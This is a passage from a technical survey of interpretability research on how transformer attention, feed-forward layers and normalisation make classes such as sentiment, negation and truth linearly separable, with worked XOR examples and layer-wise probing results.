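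These results assume ideal parameters. To study learning, Barnfield and colleagues kept L fixed and let the number of training inputs n grow in proportion to d. They proved that two gradient steps are enough to partly align q with ξ. All weights start at zero, so attention begins as a plain average, and the first step gives the final linear layer only a diluted version of ξ, which the second step uses to turn q. With more data the alignment becomes nearly perfect, but for some learning rates q points away from ξ. A poorly aligned query can make the attention classifier less accurate than plain averaging.

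They also studied a *separability threshold*, which they call capacity. It is the largest ratio α* = n/d at which a classifier can, with high probability, perfectly separate its training inputs. It describes a distribution of inputs, whereas manifold capacity describes one set of hidden states. The formulas for α* are a conjecture because their derivation includes a heuristic step. In one check, with no signal and equally common classes, the formula for the pooled classifier gives 2, which agrees with Cover's count.

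| Classifier | Signal for vanishing error, with R fixed (proved) | Separability threshold (conjectured formula) |
|---|---|---|
| Vectorised | must grow faster than √L | L times the pooled threshold |
| Pooled | must grow faster than √L | lowest in the tested case |
| Attention | above √(2 ln L) is enough | between the other two in the tested case |

The researchers tested inputs with two tokens, one of them informative, and a query they had aligned almost perfectly with ξ. Simulations with d = 2,000 agreed well with the formulas. The vectorised classifier has the highest threshold only because it works in L times as many dimensions. Per dimension, its threshold equals the pooled classifier's, and the attention classifier has the highest. With a badly aligned query, however, the attention classifier's threshold can fall below the pooled classifier's.

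### How training finds the weights

An earlier theory describes where training takes the attention scores. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied a single head with a trainable query p and a fixed linear classifier v on its output. The best token in each input is the one whose value, read through v, most favours the correct label. Write k_best for its key and k_t for the key of any other token in the same input. Now find the shortest p for which

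p · (k_best − k_t) ≥ 1

holds for every other token in every training input. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves, except that the margin here is between tokens of the same input instead of between classes.

Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that as a cap on the length of p is gradually raised, the best p within the cap turns towards this max-margin direction. As p gets longer, the gaps between scores widen, like the score advantage a in the dilution example, and nearly all the weight moves to one token. They have a similar result for training p and v together, in which v approaches the max-margin boundary between the classes.

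Their guarantees for ordinary gradient descent are much weaker. It is guaranteed to reach the best max-margin direction from any starting point only if there is a single training input and all its tokens except the best one are equally good. In general, it can select tokens that are better only than their closest competitors, and the proof assumes it starts near such a solution. When they trained an image transformer from scratch, its attention maps became sparser as the attention weight matrices grew, as predicted.

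Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, removed the need to start near a solution and let the token embeddings learn as well. They proved that after one gradient step each token's embedding has moved along v in proportion to

(occurrences in positive texts − occurrences in negative texts) / (all tokens in the dataset)

They then froze the embeddings and trained only the query. If the query's direction converges, it converges to a max-margin direction that selects every token that reveals the label. The proof assumes that each text has exactly one such token and that all other tokens are equally common in both classes. Real reviews don't fit these assumptions neatly, but in a two-layer model trained on film and business reviews, words more typical of one class still got higher attention scores.

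In the one-layer transformer analysed in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), training first makes the attention outputs of the two classes separable, and the linear layer then widens the margin between them. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) extends the max-margin result to squared error in a minimal model of a previous-token head feeding an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier match and copies it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports that training the attention scores and values together favours weights concentrated on few tokens, even when more evenly spread weights would give the same predictions. A sharp attention pattern may therefore be a by-product of training rather than something the task requires.

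### Dividing the work among heads

Selecting one token per input isn't enough for "The film was not good." A head that has learned which words are typical of favourable reviews will select "good" and get the sentiment wrong. A single head could split its weight between "not" and "good", but its one query would have to match both keys, and the same matrices W_V and W_O would have to serve both words. Two heads can each attend to one of the words and write to different subspaces of the residual stream, each with at most as many dimensions as the head's value vectors. If the subspaces overlap little, the colon's hidden state has polarity in one set of directions and negation in another, and later layers can read either one without interference. A nonlinear step still has to combine polarity and negation, as with the four corners of the square.

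In real models, much of the combining seems to happen before the information reaches the last position. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is (not) an amphibian is a". In Llama, early attention layers carry information from "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a linear classifier applied to the representation at that word could detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation. Around layer 14, attention then carries a combined meaning to the last position.

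Zhou and colleagues identified this combined meaning by applying the logit lens to the attention outputs at the last position. For "not gas", the top tokens included "solid". In more than 80% of prompts, they found at least one token related to the negated phrase. This count is generous because a match could come from any of the top ten tokens in any of nine layers, and another language model judged the matches. But the number of matches peaks at layer 14, where disabling attention also does the most damage. In more than 30% of prompts, the attention outputs also suppressed words for the original concept, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. The model therefore seems to both build the meaning of "not Y" and suppress Y, though it suppresses Y less often.

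*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a theory of how heads come to differ. In its version of the single-location task, the direction that marks the relevant token varies from one sequence to the next. The heads first turn together towards the average direction. After a delay that grows with the logarithm of the dimension, they split up along the remaining directions, starting with the one that varies most. With the standard softmax, each head ends up with a mixture of directions instead of one direction of its own.

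Extra heads can hurt performance in this model. A head that doesn't match the current sequence still has weights that add up to one, so it adds noise to the output. Sagitova and colleagues proved that the standard softmax can therefore remain well short of perfect accuracy, however strong the signal is. Variants that let a head's total weight fall below one do better. The theory averages the heads' outputs and leaves out W_O and the residual stream, so it doesn't cover separate subspaces. Sagitova and colleagues also note that redundant heads are harmless in another well-studied task, learning a linear regression from examples in the prompt.

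### Why a weight is not an explanation

An attention weight measures only how much of a token's value vector the head adds to its output. The token's effect on the model's answer also depends on the value vector itself and on what later layers do with it, so the weights alone don't explain the answer. If W_O preserves lengths, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5. In the dilution example, 7% of the head's weight on the informative token was enough for the classifier to be right 93% of the time.

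Zhou and colleagues measured how common large but uninformative attention weights are in six open-weight models. Averaged over all heads and layers, the last token put between 64% and 80% of its attention on itself and the first token, which only marks the beginning of the text. Earlier research suggests that heads attend to the first token by default when their function doesn't apply to the input, which may be how real models handle idle heads.

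To find out which attention layers matter, Zhou and colleagues restricted the heads in a few neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B so that the last token could attend only to itself and the first token. This sharply reduced accuracy on the negated prompts around layer 14, raised it around layer 17, and made little difference in much later layers. The heads around layer 17 seem to promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When they restricted all layers from a chosen one to the last, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. They chose the starting layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

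A weight near zero is easier to interpret, since it means the head took almost nothing directly from that token's position. The token's information can still arrive indirectly. Once an early layer has moved information from "not" to the position of "good", a later head at the colon can give "not" a weight near zero and still get the negation from "good".

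## What do the feed-forward and normalisation steps add?

Attention can put information about "not" and "good" into one hidden state, but a nonlinear step still has to combine them. The feed-forward step and normalisation are both nonlinear in the hidden state, so either can do this.

### Making negation linear

Let p be 1 for a favourable adjective and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let n be −1 with a negation and 1 without. The sentiment is the product p·n. For "not bad", both p and n are −1, so the product is 1. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, in which the label depends only on whether two inputs differ. It is the same square as before with new coordinates, so no line can separate the classes.

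A feed-forward layer can compute the product with four neurons. Write ReLU(z) for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

p·n = ½ [ReLU(p + n) + ReLU(−p − n) − ReLU(p − n) − ReLU(n − p)]

| Phrase | p | n | ReLU(p + n) | ReLU(−p − n) | ReLU(p − n) | ReLU(n − p) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not good | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
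| bad | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron responds to exactly one phrase, and the layer's second matrix turns that response into a shift in the favourable or unfavourable direction. If the layer writes the result along an unused direction of the residual stream, the four points keep their old coordinates and gain a third. They become (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A plane can separate these corners into any two groups, so later layers can extract polarity, negation or sentiment with a linear step.

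Two neurons are enough if the layer also subtracts a constant, since ReLU(p + n) + ReLU(−p − n) − 1 gives the same four results. But this version depends on p and n having the expected size. If a strong adjective has p = 3 and the negation has n = −1, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, which has the wrong sign. The four-neuron version gives −1, because its result always has the sign of p·n and the size of whichever input is smaller in magnitude.

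Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the gated feed-forward layer, SwiGLU, that modern language models use. Each of its neurons takes two linear readings of the hidden state, passes one through the function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), and multiplies the results. Because Swish(p) − Swish(−p) = p, two gated neurons compute the product exactly for all values of p and n:

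n · Swish(p) − n · Swish(−p) = p·n

Attention could in principle replace the feed-forward layer. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that one attention head can imitate one neuron if the neuron's activation function is Swish or a rescaled version of it. The head attends only to the current token and a constant extra token, and the softmax over these two supplies the nonlinearity. But replacing a feed-forward layer takes one head per neuron, so an eight-head layer in the 2017 transformer would have needed 2,048 more heads.

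### Traces of the product in real models

The truth of a statement has the same XOR structure as sentiment. "The Sun is not a planet" is true because the Sun and "planet" don't belong together and the sentence contains a negation. Vicidomini (2026, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*) tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. He estimated a truth direction from affirmative statements only and measured its AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Chance is 0.5. The direction scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked false negated statements above true ones about 92% of the time.

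Such a direction mostly tracks whether the subject and the predicate belong together. However, the sum of the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements scored 0.954 on the negated ones, so the hidden states also contain something close to the product. A short calculation shows how much. Let p now be 1 if subject and predicate belong together and −1 if they don't. The average hidden states of the four kinds of statement always have the form

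constant + p a + n b + (p·n) c

for some vectors a, b and c. The difference between true and false is then 2c + 2a for affirmative statements and 2c − 2a for negated ones. If the model had only added up its inputs, c would be zero and the two differences would point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Vicidomini measured −0.415. If a and c are at right angles, c is therefore about 0.64 times as long as a.

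This doesn't establish which step computed the product. Across fourteen small models, Vicidomini found that attention contributed more to the truth direction than the feed-forward step did at the layer where truth was easiest to read.

Negated prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" provide more direct evidence about the feed-forward layers. Zhou and colleagues found that the hidden state of a negated phrase in Llama-3.1-8B looks like a vector for "not" added to a vector for the phrase, and they point out that addition alone can't produce the right answer. The components that most increased the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's were mainly feed-forward layers between about layer 17 and layer 25, after the attention layers that carry the combined meaning to the last position.

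The contribution of the feed-forward layers was examined with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split a vector into a few components that people can often interpret. When the prompt excluded gases, attention supplied "solid", and a component of the feed-forward output in layer 22 then promoted "metal" and "silver". When the prompt was about operating systems that are not open source, a component in layer 21 promoted "Windows". But the evidence is thin, because only 8 of about 20 prompts inspected by hand had interpretable components of this kind.

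### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In the XOR construction, each neuron detects one pattern and adds one vector in response. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that whole feed-forward layers work like this. Written neuron by neuron, the layer's output is

FF(x) = Σ_i ReLU(k_i · x) v_i + b

where x is the (normalised) hidden state. The *key* k_i contains the weights with which neuron i reads x, and the *value* v_i is the vector that the neuron adds when it is active. The neuron for "not bad" has the key (−1, −1), and its value is half a step in the favourable direction. Attention also combines values according to how well keys match, but it computes its keys and values from the tokens in the prompt. In a feed-forward layer they are fixed weights, and there is no softmax to make the coefficients add up to one.

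A memory of this kind can make a scattered class linearly separable. Favourable reviews may praise the acting, call the film "not bad" or recommend it to friends, and the hidden states for these phrases may have little in common. If each phrase has its own key and all the values share a component in one direction, the layer moves the whole class in that direction.

Geva and colleagues checked how well the keys of a trained model match recognisable patterns. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each of the model's 16 layers. For each of these 160 keys, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the first nine layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in later layers responded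 more to topics, such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the readout matrix to find its top token, then checked whether that token matched the next word in the text that most activated the corresponding key. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. As with the logit lens, poor results in the lower layers are only weak evidence about what the values there encode.

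A single memory rarely determines the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual value. The class information is therefore usually in the sum of hundreds of contributions, and the XOR table's four clean detectors are an idealisation. The 25 strongest examples for each key also provide little evidence of what the key does when it is only weakly active.

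Ye and colleagues tested the idea on newer models, including Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, by comparing the original neurons with the components that sparse autoencoders find. In one test, they trained classifiers on the activations to predict properties such as sentiment. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers scored 0.876 using the original neurons and 0.879 using the autoencoder's components. This suggests that the model's own keys and values divide up its computation nearly as well as the autoencoder's components do. However, a transformer with random weights scored 0.837 on the same test, so most of the score doesn't depend on what the model learned.

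### Comparing two lengths with a flat boundary

Some decisions need no nonlinear step between the inputs and the decision if the model stores the inputs in suitable directions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Emails and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, the model has to compare the number of characters left on the line, r, with the length of the next word, ℓ. The word fits if ℓ ≤ r.

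The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute r, the number of characters left on the line. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains so far. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Their query and key matrices rotate the curve for counts relative to the curve for line widths, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. As a result, these heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near. Each head responds most at a different distance from the end. The output of one head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the sum of the heads' outputs can.

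To study the final decision, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states about 90% of the way through the model, separately for each value of r and each value of ℓ. The averages for r and the averages for ℓ lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When they added every average for r to every average for ℓ, a single plane separated the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, the same plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the remaining error comes from using the actual next word to determine ℓ, since Haiku doesn't always predict that word.

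A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose each remaining character adds a vector a of length 1 to the hidden state, and each character of the next word adds a vector b of length 1. With r characters remaining and a next word of ℓ characters, the hidden state is r a + ℓ b. If a and b are perpendicular, r and ℓ are the coordinates of a point, and the diagonal ℓ = r is the edge of the region where the word fits. The point (6, 5) is on the side where the word fits, and (5, 6) is on the other. If a and b were the same vector, both cases would give 11a, and no later step could distinguish them.

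For angles in between, choose the shortest w with w · a = 1 and w · b = −1. The score w · (r a + ℓ b) equals r − ℓ, which is at least 0 if the word fits and at most −1 if it doesn't. If θ is the angle between a and b, w has length 1/sin(θ/2), so the gap between the classes is

gap = sin(θ/2)

The gap is 0.71 when a and b are at a right angle but only 0.09 when they are 10 degrees apart. It would be largest, at 1, if they pointed in opposite directions, but the hidden state would then contain only the difference r − ℓ. Perpendicular directions give a fairly large gap and leave both lengths readable.

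The arrangement helps because the rule is linear in r and ℓ. No choice of directions for p and n would make their product linear. After the comparison, a single neuron can respond to words that don't fit and stay inactive for those that do. Gurnee and colleagues found components that were active only when the word didn't fit and that raised the probability of a line break.

Removing the subspace that represents the number of remaining characters had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the vector for the true number with the average vector for another number changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

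A small change to the prompt could disrupt the same mechanism. The string "@@" marks the start of a changed section in files that compare two versions of a program. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones mostly came from code.

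Gurnee and colleagues regard the flat boundary as part of the explanation and expect some further mechanism for words of several tokens. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes how a small transformer learned to break lines at one fixed width. Early in training, removing the subspace for the character count did not affect the predictions, but removing it did more and more damage as the curve formed.

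### Normalisation as a nonlinear step

Normalisation can also solve the negation problem, without any neurons that use ReLU or Swish. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, give a geometric solution to XOR that translates easily into p and n. First compute s = p + n, which is 2 for "good", −2 for "not bad" and 0 for the two unfavourable phrases. Then form the vector (s, 1) and divide it by its length. Its second entry becomes

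1 / √(s² + 1)

or about 0.45 for the favourable phrases and exactly 1 for the unfavourable ones. A threshold of 0.7 separates them. Before the division, the second entry was 1 in all four cases and contained no information.

Ni and colleagues proved that linear steps and layer normalisation alone can fit any two-class labelling of m distinct points. Three neurons per layer are enough, but the number of layers in their construction grows in proportion to m. A model with feed-forward layers can do this much more efficiently.

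Normalisation lets a later linear step use a curved boundary in the original space, but only if that step has an offset, meaning a nonzero threshold. Dividing a vector v by its length can't change the sign of w · v, so with a threshold of zero the boundary stays flat. With a positive threshold t, the condition (w · v) / |v| > t is the same as w · v > t|v|, and its boundary is a cone around w.

### How normalisation can create a truth direction

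Ravfogel and colleagues used this effect to explain how a model could learn to separate true statements from false ones. They suspected that false statements tend to occur together in training text, so that recognising one helps a model predict the next. In a collection of news articles labelled by experts, 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false. If falsehoods were independent, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases. The observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

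They turned this into an artificial language in which every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "France" and "Spain", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "Madrid". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that notices a mistake in y should therefore be less confident about y′. If there are many attributes, this can save it up to

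−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the last token. The saving is one bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model in the theory has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. Each token z has an input vector e_z and an output vector u_z, which the readout uses to score that token, and the model adds a position vector p_t at position t. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The hidden state at position t, before normalisation, is

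e_z + p_t + average over positions 1 to t of W(e + p)

where W is the value matrix, the only part that the model learns. The model then divides this vector by its length and applies the readout.

During training, W developed a regular structure. For a subject x and an attribute y, it is approximately

W e_x = β₁ u_g(x) − α₁ e_x

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs and all four coefficients are positive. If they all equal 1, W turns "France" into u_Paris − e_France and "Paris" into e_France − u_Paris. These cancel exactly. "Rome" becomes e_Italy − u_Rome, which doesn't cancel anything that "France" contributes, so four vectors are left over.

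In the hidden state at y, the second token, the contributions of the two position vectors to the attention average cancel if their coefficients are also equal, and each remaining contribution has a weight of ½.

| Text | Hidden state before normalisation | Length | Share along p₂ before | Share along p₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | e_Paris + p₂ | √2 | 1 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |
| France Rome | e_Rome + p₂ + ½(u_Paris − e_France + e_Italy − u_Rome) | √3 | 1 | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |

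The position vector plays the same role as the constant entry in the XOR example. It contributes equally to the representations of true and false texts until the model divides each representation by its length, which is larger for false texts. After that, any threshold between 0.58 and 0.71 along p₂ separates the classes, whichever countries and capitals the text contains.

Theorem 2 in the paper shows that, for general coefficients, normalisation allows a linear separator at y whenever α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ isn't zero, and that no choice of coefficients allows one without normalisation. The second part follows from the same argument about the square. Before normalisation, the hidden state is a vector that depends on x plus a vector that depends on y, so the states for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Checking whether two things match is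 therefore an XOR problem, which averaging with fixed weights can't solve.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on the margin, which is 0.149 when all coefficients are 1. That number is too high, because the proof in the appendix omits the attention weight of ½ when computing the length of the false state. With the weight included, the threshold halfway between the classes is about 0.065 from each. The error doesn't affect whether the separator exists.

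Normalisation also changes how confident the model is about y′. At x′, each position has a weight of one third. If all coefficients are 1 and the position terms cancel, only "Madrid" gets a positive score after "France Paris Spain". After "France Rome Spain", the contribution u_Paris from "France" remains, so "Paris" and "Madrid" tie. The hidden state is also longer, so normalisation makes both scores smaller. The model is then less confident in the correct answer, which is what the training text rewards.

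### Truth encoding in trained models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained a one-layer model in which the embeddings and attention could change too. The training data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were true. Within the first 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false texts. The truth encoding appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million texts. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the memorised answer a lower probability after a false pair.

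A linear classifier could distinguish true from false texts only after the normalisation step, as the theory predicts. The encoding appeared later when a larger share of the texts were true, which fits the smaller benefit of having it, but it still appeared when 99.9% were true. It didn't appear when all of them were true. In the simplified model with fixed attention, it appears even then, but a model that can learn its attention gains nothing from attending to x and y if they never contain a mistake.

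Small transformers with feed-forward layers went through the same two phases when trained on English sentences about a single relation, such as where people work. These models had two to nine layers. By the end of training, a linear classifier could separate true from false contexts almost perfectly in the last layer.

The tests on Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, used statements about which language a person speaks. Linear probes distinguished true statements from false ones with more than 95% accuracy in every middle and late layer. When the researchers put two false statements before the one the model had to complete, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true statements.

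This is what one would expect if the model uses the truth of earlier statements to predict later ones. But a model that merely continued a pattern of wrong answers would behave in the same way, so they also intervened on the truth direction. They computed the average hidden states for true and false statements, μ_T and μ_F, and added

3 (μ_T − μ_F)

to the hidden states at every position in layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. The direction can therefore influence what the model writes, but this isn't evidence that normalisation creates it.

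In a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation itself made true and false contexts separable. The truth signal built up over many layers. They also examined the model at many stages of its training. After 3,000 steps, it completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for the truth of the preceding statements had an AUC of 0.59. At the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83. Memorisation was again ahead at first, but both increased gradually, without the sudden second phase of the small models.

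They therefore present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and probably not the only one. Their artificial language has a single relation between subjects and attributes, and its false statements are random, whereas real falsehoods are usually plausible. The mechanism also depends on looking up memorised facts, so it can't explain how a model recognises the truth of a statement it has to work out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in later layers for reasoning tasks than for factual ones, which would make sense if the two kinds of task involve different computations.

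Models may not need normalisation for this purpose. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from all the GPT-2 models. In the largest, the prediction loss rose by only 0.03. The original models have "confidence neurons", which work through the final normalisation to make predictions more or less certain, and these were inactive in the new versions. GPT-2 therefore uses normalisation to regulate its confidence, as the small model of true and false texts does, but it can predict text almost as well without it. Probing the new versions for truth would show whether their feed-forward and attention layers can separate true from false statements on their own.

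## How does separability change as layers are stacked?

Attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation can each make classes separable, and a large model applies all three dozens of times. In trained language models, next-token prediction improves at a fairly regular rate from layer to layer, on average. But individual properties become readable at particular depths, and some become less readable again before the last layer.

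### A law of even progress

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, looked for a counterpart to a regularity that they had found in image classifiers a year earlier. The earlier law is about *separation fuzziness*, which compares the spread within classes to the distance between them:

fuzziness = trace(S_W S_B⁺)

Here S_W is the covariance of the hidden states around their own class averages, and S_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The sign ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts S_B only in the directions in which the class averages differ. For two equally common classes, the formula reduces to

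fuzziness = (variance within the classes along the line through their averages) / (half the distance between the averages)²

In trained image classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet, each layer multiplied the fuzziness by roughly the same factor ρ, so after l layers about ρ^l of the original fuzziness remained. This pattern appeared only late in training.

Fuzziness can rise while the classes stay linearly separable. The four film reviews at (2, 1), (3, 2), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have a fuzziness of 0.08. Stretching the points tenfold parallel to the boundary raises the fuzziness to 1.28, but the same line still separates them with the same margin.

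In a language model, the natural classes are the possible next tokens. Fuzziness still tended to fall with depth in the four language models for which He and Su report it, but not at a regular rate. They suggest the rate is irregular because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, and because different tokens can follow the same context. For example, the next word after "The film was" may be "good" or "bad", but the hidden state is the same in both cases, so no layer can separate them.

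They therefore switched to a different measure. Every token has an index, which is its number in the vocabulary list. Let x be the index of the next token, x̂ the best linear prediction of x from the hidden state, and x̄ the average index. The *prediction residual* is

PR = Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

where the sums run over all positions in a collection of texts. This is the share of the variance in x that the linear prediction leaves unexplained. In layer l, it was approximately

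PR_l = ρ^(l−1) PR_1

The law held for transformers of up to 14 billion parameters and for two other kinds of language model, RWKV and Mamba. The correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of PR ranged from −0.983 to −0.997. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and clear after about 8,000 of the 143,000 steps.

These correlations make the evidence for the law look stronger than it is. In GPT-1, which has 12 layers, ρ is about 0.993, so PR falls by only about 7% between the first layer and the last. Over such a small range, falling by a constant factor per layer looks almost the same as falling by a constant amount. The token index is also an odd thing to predict, because common tokenisers give lower numbers to more frequent combinations of characters. PR therefore partly measures whether the hidden state predicts a common token or a rare one. When He and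 Su shuffled the vocabulary, PR still fell with depth, but less regularly. For each model, they also usually chose the text collection, out of eight, that gave the strongest correlation. With one of the other collections, the law was no longer clear.

The average prediction can follow a perfectly regular law across layers even if the layers contribute unequally to individual properties. If thirty properties each became readable in a single step, but at thirty different layers, their average would improve evenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a negation is readable at the negated word by layer 4, but the combined meaning reaches the last position only around layer 14.

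### Layer profiles

Researchers apply the same test at every layer to see where a property becomes readable. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) did this for models including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT. They used 32 English tasks from a benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

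Only ten of the 32 tasks are ordinary classification. The others include grouping similar texts and rating how close two sentences are in meaning. These tasks depend on distances between representations, so stretching the representation space can lower the score even if the classes remain perfectly separable.

The middle layers have a much smaller advantage when the only measure is linear classification. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They trained linear classifiers on the average of all the token vectors in each text. Accuracy using the residual stream at 60% of the model's depth ranged from 1.1 percentage points below that of the last layer to 1.3 points above it.

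Odonnat and colleagues gained more by reading a different vector in the same layer. The normalised vector that enters the feed-forward step at 60% depth beat the last layer's residual stream by 2.0 to 3.5 points, and the best depth for this vector was always between about 50% and 70%. This is possibly because normalisation gives all token vectors a similar length before they are averaged, whereas the longest vectors dominate an average of raw hidden states. The gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose this vector and depth after seeing results on the same tasks.

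Other studies find the clearest separation near the final layer. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, compared texts on six scientific topics in 11 models and found that the topics became more clearly separable in deeper layers. *CLUE* (2025) reports a similar trend for a model's successful and failed attempts at problems, based on how the hidden states change during each attempt. When projected onto two dimensions, these changes largely overlap between the two groups in shallow layers but form compact clusters in the final layers. The distance between the average changes for the two groups also typically peaks in the final layers. However, this distance can grow just because the vectors get longer, even if the groups overlap as much as before.

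In a third pattern, separability rises and then drops. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 probes on the layers of four models, using 215 prompts from 16 task categories. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable at earlier layers than others. In Mistral-7B, probe accuracy fell in the late layers. These layer-by-layer results are rough because there were only 13 prompts per category on average, and Bouwens draws conclusions only about early, middle and late layers.

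### Why the profiles disagree

Studies disagree about the best layer partly because they test different properties. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* averaged the hidden states of sentences that share a structure or a meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a very large open-weight model. Subtracting such an average from a sentence's vector strongly changed its similarity to sentences with the same structure or meaning, which suggests that both syntax and meaning are encoded at least partly linearly. But the encoding of syntax varied across layers differently from the encoding of meaning. A study of sentence structure and a study of topics could therefore correctly identify different best layers in the same model.

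Probe accuracy at each layer also depends on which token positions the probe reads. An average over all tokens includes the hidden state of "superb" itself, so a probe on that average can detect a favourable review before attention has moved any sentiment information to other tokens. A probe at the final colon can succeed only after attention has moved that information to the colon. For the same property, accuracy at the colon should therefore rise in later layers.

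Preprocessing can change the results even for the same property, position and model. Bouwens standardised the hidden states before training the probes. With raw hidden states, the detailed ordering of layers had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ordering from standardised states. Scaling each hidden state to length 1 instead gave a correlation of 0.101. Standardising each coordinate is an invertible affine map, so it can't change which classes are separable. But a penalty on large weights acts differently on rescaled coordinates, so a probe may find a different boundary from the same 215 examples. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, many boundaries fit the training data, and they can differ in accuracy on new prompts.

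### Why the last layers can lose class information

At every layer but the last, a token's hidden state both stores context that later tokens can retrieve through attention and prepares the prediction of the next token. No attention step follows the last layer, so only the readout uses the final hidden state. Information kept there lowers the training loss only if it helps predict the next token.

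In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) measured this shift in a 12-layer transformer with 92 million parameters, not counting embeddings. At each layer, a linear probe predicted the previous token from the current token's hidden state. The probe's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct token. The loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%.

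Kim also built models with two stacks of layers that have separate weights. The state stack stores context, and the prediction stack reads that context to predict the next token. The table includes a version with 12 layers in each stack.

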